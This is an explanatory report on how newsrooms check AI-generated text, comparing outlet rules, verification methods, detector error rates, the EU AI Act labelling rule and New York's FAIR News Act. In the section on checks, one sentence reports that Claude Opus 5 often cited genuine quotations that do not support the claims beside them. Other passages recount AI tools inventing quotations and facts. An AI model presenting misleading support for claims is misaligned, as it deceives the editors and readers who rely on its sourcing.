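Surveys and newsrooms measure AI use far more often than they measure checking. VG regularly measures how many of its journalists use AI, and the share reached a record 60 percent during the election, against a goal of 80 percent. VG has not reported a similar figure for how many of them opened the original document to check AI text.

In a survey of 448 newsrooms by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, the most common measure of AI's success was time saved, which 42 percent reported. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which cites the survey, describes some newsrooms where journalists use tools such as ChatGPT with no formal rules or oversight, often because nobody has time to write a policy.

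No survey seems to have asked journalists how often they compare AI text with its source. Answers to such a survey would probably be too favourable, because journalists who admit to skipping the check may be admitting to breaking a rule, and they cannot report errors they did not notice. The quiz makers at NRK, VG and TV2 told Reisjå and Løvlie that their work would have been the same without AI, although the one at TV2 had also described errors that AI caused. The quiz maker at Dagbladet said he did not know whether his work would have been the same. Reisjå and Løvlie suggest that researchers watch newsrooms at work and analyse what they publish, which would give a better answer than a questionnaire.

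In a survey across six countries by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, only a third of people thought that journalists always or often check AI output. The survey did not measure how often journalists do check, but it suggests that a promise of human review reassures few people.

### Desks that publish at high volume

The business site Quartz publishes most of its daily web reporting under one reporter's name. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles by this reporter on 8 October, and estimates the total at about 20,000 words a day. Most are rewrites of material from other sources, on subjects including dog breeds, the energy sector and cybersecurity. The evidence of AI use is the volume of articles and a detector that scored one feature as entirely AI-written. Waugh thinks the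 owner, the software company Redbrick, is concentrating on newsletters, which appear to contain original journalism, and filling the website cheaply.

At that pace, a ten-hour day leaves between 11 and 12 minutes for each of the 52 articles. Reading the 20,000 words once, at about 240 words a minute, takes nearly an hour and a half, and reading source articles of the same length doubles that. One person could just about compare every rewrite with its source if they did little else but choose and publish stories. They would have no time to phone anybody or learn a subject, so an error in the source article would go straight into the rewrite.

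Cleveland.com's AI-assisted desk published a story under an absent reporter's name. When a reporter does both the reporting and the writing, the byline identifies someone who can vouch for the facts. On a desk where those jobs are separate, the site needs another record of who checked what, so that an editor with a question knows whom to ask.

Publishers argue that AI gives reporters time for better work. Dagbladet has a tool for "quotation stories", short items based on other outlets' reporting. A reporter enters a Daily Mail article, gets a draft in seconds, edits it and posts it. The AI manager said some staff wrote three in an evening while also doing "actually important journalistic work", and the journalist Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed there agreed that he had more time for his own projects. Small newsrooms could gain the most, because they have the fewest reporters to spare. But Martin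 Schori of the Swedish daily Aftonbladet told the newsletter News Machines that the paper makes little use of its tools for rewriting press releases, because he was not sure readers wanted "tons of articles created by AI".

Critics reply that the time savings depend on checking lightly. The Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* argues that the point of AI is to reduce the number of steps that need a person, so requiring a person to validate every decision removes much of the speed. The Norwegian evidence suggests that this is true of only some tasks. Bergens Tidende's reporters save time even when they check, because they wrote the original, while NRK's quiz maker saved none. A reporter rewriting someone else's story about the energy sector is closer to the quiz maker, and at 50 stories a day has a strong incentive to trust the draft.

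Approval also comes too late to catch some problems. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Many had customized AI tools for their own work and used them to find sources as well as to write. An editor who approves the finished story cannot see which sources the tool missed, and the reporter may not know either. Interviewees mostly expected better prompts or models to fix such gaps. The study is about the diversity of news, but a missing source can make a story misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

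### Competing rules

Some outlets ban AI writing. The Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT to edit them, which broke its strict policy. According to Tobitt, The Sydney Morning Herald withdrew a piece by an academic who had acknowledged that AI helped her write it. The Financial Times also bars AI writing, and attached a note to a column by the economist Ricardo Hausmann. A ban is easy to explain to contributors, and it spares editors from judging how much AI help is too much. It also protects the reader's assumption that the bylined author chose the words, which is a separate matter from accuracy.

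Bans on AI use are hard to enforce. King Features had one when its freelancer used AI for the summer reading list. A ban may even make checking harder, because contributors who break it have a reason to hide their AI use, and editors then read the AI draft as lightly as they usually read a trusted writer's work.

The Wall Street Journal leaves responsibility with the author, as it did with the column by Stanley Druckenmiller, the investor who said he writes everything with AI. A reasonable argument for this is that executives and politicians often had help with their columns before chatbots existed, and a named author answers for every claim, no matter who typed it. The rule also avoids accusing someone based on a detector's score. But it only determines who is to blame for errors, and the newspaper will still print figures the author has not checked.

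After its reporter published invented quotations, Ars Technica wrote a narrower rule, which forbids staff to use AI to extract or summarise material they attribute to a source. That use of AI caused the error, and the same rule, if followed, would have prevented The New York Times' false quotation from Pierre Poilievre and most of Peter Vandermeersch's. But the rule also gives up one of AI's more useful functions, since a model can find the relevant passages in a 300-page report much faster than a reporter can. A newsroom could keep that function by letting reporters use AI to locate a passage, provided they copy the words from the document itself.

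The rules close different routes by which errors get in:

| Rule | Outlets | Route it would close | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI writing | Financial Times, Crikey, Sydney Morning Herald | AI drafts and AI edits, such as the one that added Guardian sentences to a book review | Quotations that sources wrote with a chatbot |
| The author is responsible | Wall Street Journal | None | Any error the author misses |
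| No AI extraction or summaries of attributed material | Ars Technica | AI notes that turn into quotations | Facts from an open chatbot, such as Politiken's fact box |
| AI may shorten a story but not write it | Bergens Tidende | AI drafts | Errors in the short version that the reporter and editor both miss |
| Know the story first, then review all output | Dagbladet | Drafts on subjects the reporter has not looked into | Errors that look right to the reporter |

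None of these rules would have kept the invented art therapist from being quoted, because the reporters who quoted her did not need to use AI themselves. No outlet seems to have published error counts from before and after it adopted a rule, so the table shows what each rule should do if people follow it. Ars Technica had a written AI policy, and its reporter broke it.

### Which checks work

Comparing quotations with the original is the easiest check, and probably the most effective against fabricated ones. If the source is a document or a transcript, the editor can search it for the whole quoted sentence. This would have caught Ars Technica's false quotations and also Berlingske's shortened one, whose exact wording does not appear in the report. Because finding an exact match takes no judgement, ordinary software could check every quotation in a story and give the editor a list of failures.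 The evidence for this method comes from reconstructing known cases, and nobody seems to have tested it on a newsroom's daily output.

The search cannot check a quotation from an interview unless the reporter hands over the recording. It also misses genuine quotations that do not support the claims beside them, which Claude Opus 5 often used in tests.

Calling the source covers some of those gaps, and The Local's editor exposed Victoria Goldiee this way. A call can also reveal that an expert does not exist. Calling takes longer than searching, though, and a source who did say something embarrassing may deny it. An email is a weaker check, as the impostor at *Science* showed.

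Identity checks catch contributors who are not who they claim to be. At the Mississippi Free Press and Wired, payment details exposed the fake writers. A video call and a confirmed bank name before commissioning would expose them earlier. When a pitch comes in the name of an established journalist, an outlet could also write to that journalist at an address it finds independently. These checks don't test an article's accuracy, and they would not have flagged Vandermeersch, who used his real identity.

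Detectors can help an editor decide which articles to check first. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted articles are AI-written, and a detector misses three in ten of them, roughly what Pangram may have missed on websites known for AI text. It catches 35. The number of innocent writers it flags depends heavily on the kind of text:

| False positive rate | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
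|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as on edited opinion pieces | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| 1.84%, as on general web articles | 35 | 17 | 33% |

At the higher rate, an editor who rejected every flagged article would treat one writer in three unfairly. At either rate, 15 AI-written articles go unflagged. A flagged article may also be accurate, so a flag is only a reason to ask the writer for notes and sources.

Fact-checking software has done less well in newsrooms so far. NRK and TV2 each hired an outside company to build a system to check politicians' claims during live debates. NRK first planned to show the results to viewers, then only to presenters, but neither plan worked. Its manager said a debate may contain 300 claims, of which about three are worth checking, and the system could not tell which. TV2's manager said the technology "was simply not good enough for us to use it for anything". NRK also wanted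 to analyse some 10,000 TikTok videos for misleading stories, which was too many to check by hand, but it would have had to go through just as many AI fact-checks.

These 2025 systems did a hard task quickly, and current models would probably do better. Checking a finished draft against its source documents is also easier. The nearest example is the second model at Schibsted, but its rejection rate of one in six is not its catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions it rejects. Schibsted could estimate the catch rate by having journalists check random samples of the rejected and accepted suggestions for errors.

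### Labels and readers' trust

The audit of American newspapers found that outlets rarely disclose their use of AI. One reason is that they expect readers to think less of the story. NRK's AI manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that audiences tended to become sceptical when they learned AI was involved. He thought AI could produce valuable journalism, but that it might not be worth using if it made audiences trust the broadcaster less.

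In January 2025, all four Norwegian newsrooms had rules requiring clear labels on content made with AI. By the election, labelling had become less clear and consistent. Dagbladet had removed its labels because, its manager said, AI was now part of so many stages of writing. VG replaced its rule that staff must clearly label AI-generated content with a vaguer duty to explain how AI is part of its journalism. Its manager said the paper does not announce its use of Excel either. Both papers put a link to general information about AI at the foot of every article. None of the party quizzes carried a label.

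The comparison with Excel is only partly fair. Unlike a spreadsheet, AI can invent a politician's position, and a reader who knew that an intern had used AI to summarise the party programmes might have checked a surprising result. But if every article made with AI at any stage carried a label, the labels would soon be useless to readers. TV2's quiz maker would have liked more openness about her own use of AI, and worried that people lose confidence in everything when they cannot tell what is AI.

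Experiments on academic writing support the managers' fear, since evaluators preferred text labelled as human-written even when the label was false. If news readers react the same way, an outlet that labels AI text honestly will lose trust, while a rival that says nothing will keep it. A more informative label might reduce this loss of trust. For example, a note in Kristiania University of Applied Sciences' *Can we leave fact checking to AI?* explains that AI created the summary and the editors checked it. Research that Yu and colleagues cite suggests that audiences' acceptance depends on transparency, human oversight and the stage at which AI is involved. But few readers believe that journalists check AI output, so many may doubt a note that says editors did.

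### The European Union's labelling rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to clearly disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or altered by AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* includes politics, public health, consumer safety and scientific or cultural developments among these matters, so most news would qualify. Text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, with the lower of the two as the limit for small companies.

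The exemption depends on what counts as "review." In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) says a reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, and an editor must be able to reject the text on substantive grounds, including fact-checking. A spelling check, quick approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy does not count. The Commission's examples of text that needs a label include an article that a second AI system has reviewed and a human editor has checked only for grammar.

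The guidelines also cover AI changes made after an editor has signed off. Any substantive change ends the exemption, and the text needs a label unless someone reviews it again. The rule does not ban a final AI polish, but because a polish can add errors after the last check, it gives publishers a legal reason to have someone read the result.

The rule can apply to press offices too, since it depends on the text's purpose, not its publisher. The Commission's examples of exempt text include public safety warnings approved by an official and sustainability reports reviewed by a company's compliance staff. An organisation that posted AI-written health advice without a proper review would need to label it. A journalist still cannot infer that the figures in a European company's unlabelled release are right, because the company may consider its own review sufficient.

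National authorities, which do most of the enforcing, will find it hard to prove that a review was superficial, because an article that an editor skimmed looks the same from the outside as one that an editor checked line by line. Publishers could keep records of who checked each article and against what, which would also help them trace errors. Yu and colleagues raise the deeper objection that even a conscientious reviewer sees only the finished text and not the choices an AI tool made earlier. Labels will not show whether checking has improved either, because a newsroom that starts checking properly and one that only claims to will both publish without them.

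### New York's newsroom bill

New York could become the first American state to regulate how news organisations use AI. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), in the version the legislature passed in June, would require a conspicuous notice at the top of any news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI. It would apply to any such content accessible in the state. The attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

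The bill first introduced in the New York State Senate in July 2025 also required a human worker with the power to reject or change AI content to review it before publication. The version that passed does not include that requirement or protections against AI replacing newsroom staff. It keeps only a labeling requirement, which exempts content eligible for copyright registration.

The exemption makes New York's bill quite different from the European rule, under which a publisher avoids the label by examining the substance of the text. Federal guidance allows copyright in a work containing AI text if a person contributed enough of the authorship, which officials decide case by case. An editor who thoroughly rewrote an AI draft for style might therefore avoid New York's label without checking a single fact, while an accurate automated weather report would probably need one. Neither measure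 would have required a label on the Ars Technica story for the words its reporter wrote himself, and New York's probably would not have required one for the false quotations, which were a small part of the article.

Supporters present the bill as a way to restore trust. The New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* lists unions of journalists, writers and actors among its supporters, and these unions have an interest in discouraging publishers from replacing their members with AI. The Senate sponsor, Patricia Fahy, said that soon after she introduced the bill, an apparently AI-generated website with no named staff reported that the bill had already passed.

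The Senate approved the bill by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1. Whittaker (2026), in *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*, reports that one opponent, Senator George Borrello, questioned who would decide what "substantially composed" means and warned that an attorney general could bring politically motivated cases. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that small outlets could not afford to settle a copyright question for every article, and so would label everything or give up AI. New York's publishers and broadcasters also oppose the bill, arguing that the constitution bars the state from regulating the press in this way.

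On 1 October the newsroom bill was still awaiting a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul, and there appears to be no later report that she has signed or vetoed it. In June Whittaker thought she was likely to sign. On 20 November, however, she vetoed a separate bill that would have made AI companies warn users that chatbots may be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she called it an inflexible, one-size-fits-all approach that might raise constitutional problems. Publishers make a similar complaint about the newsroom bill, but it is narrower. It covers only news media and exempts work with enough human authorship, so the veto is weak evidence of how she will decide on it.
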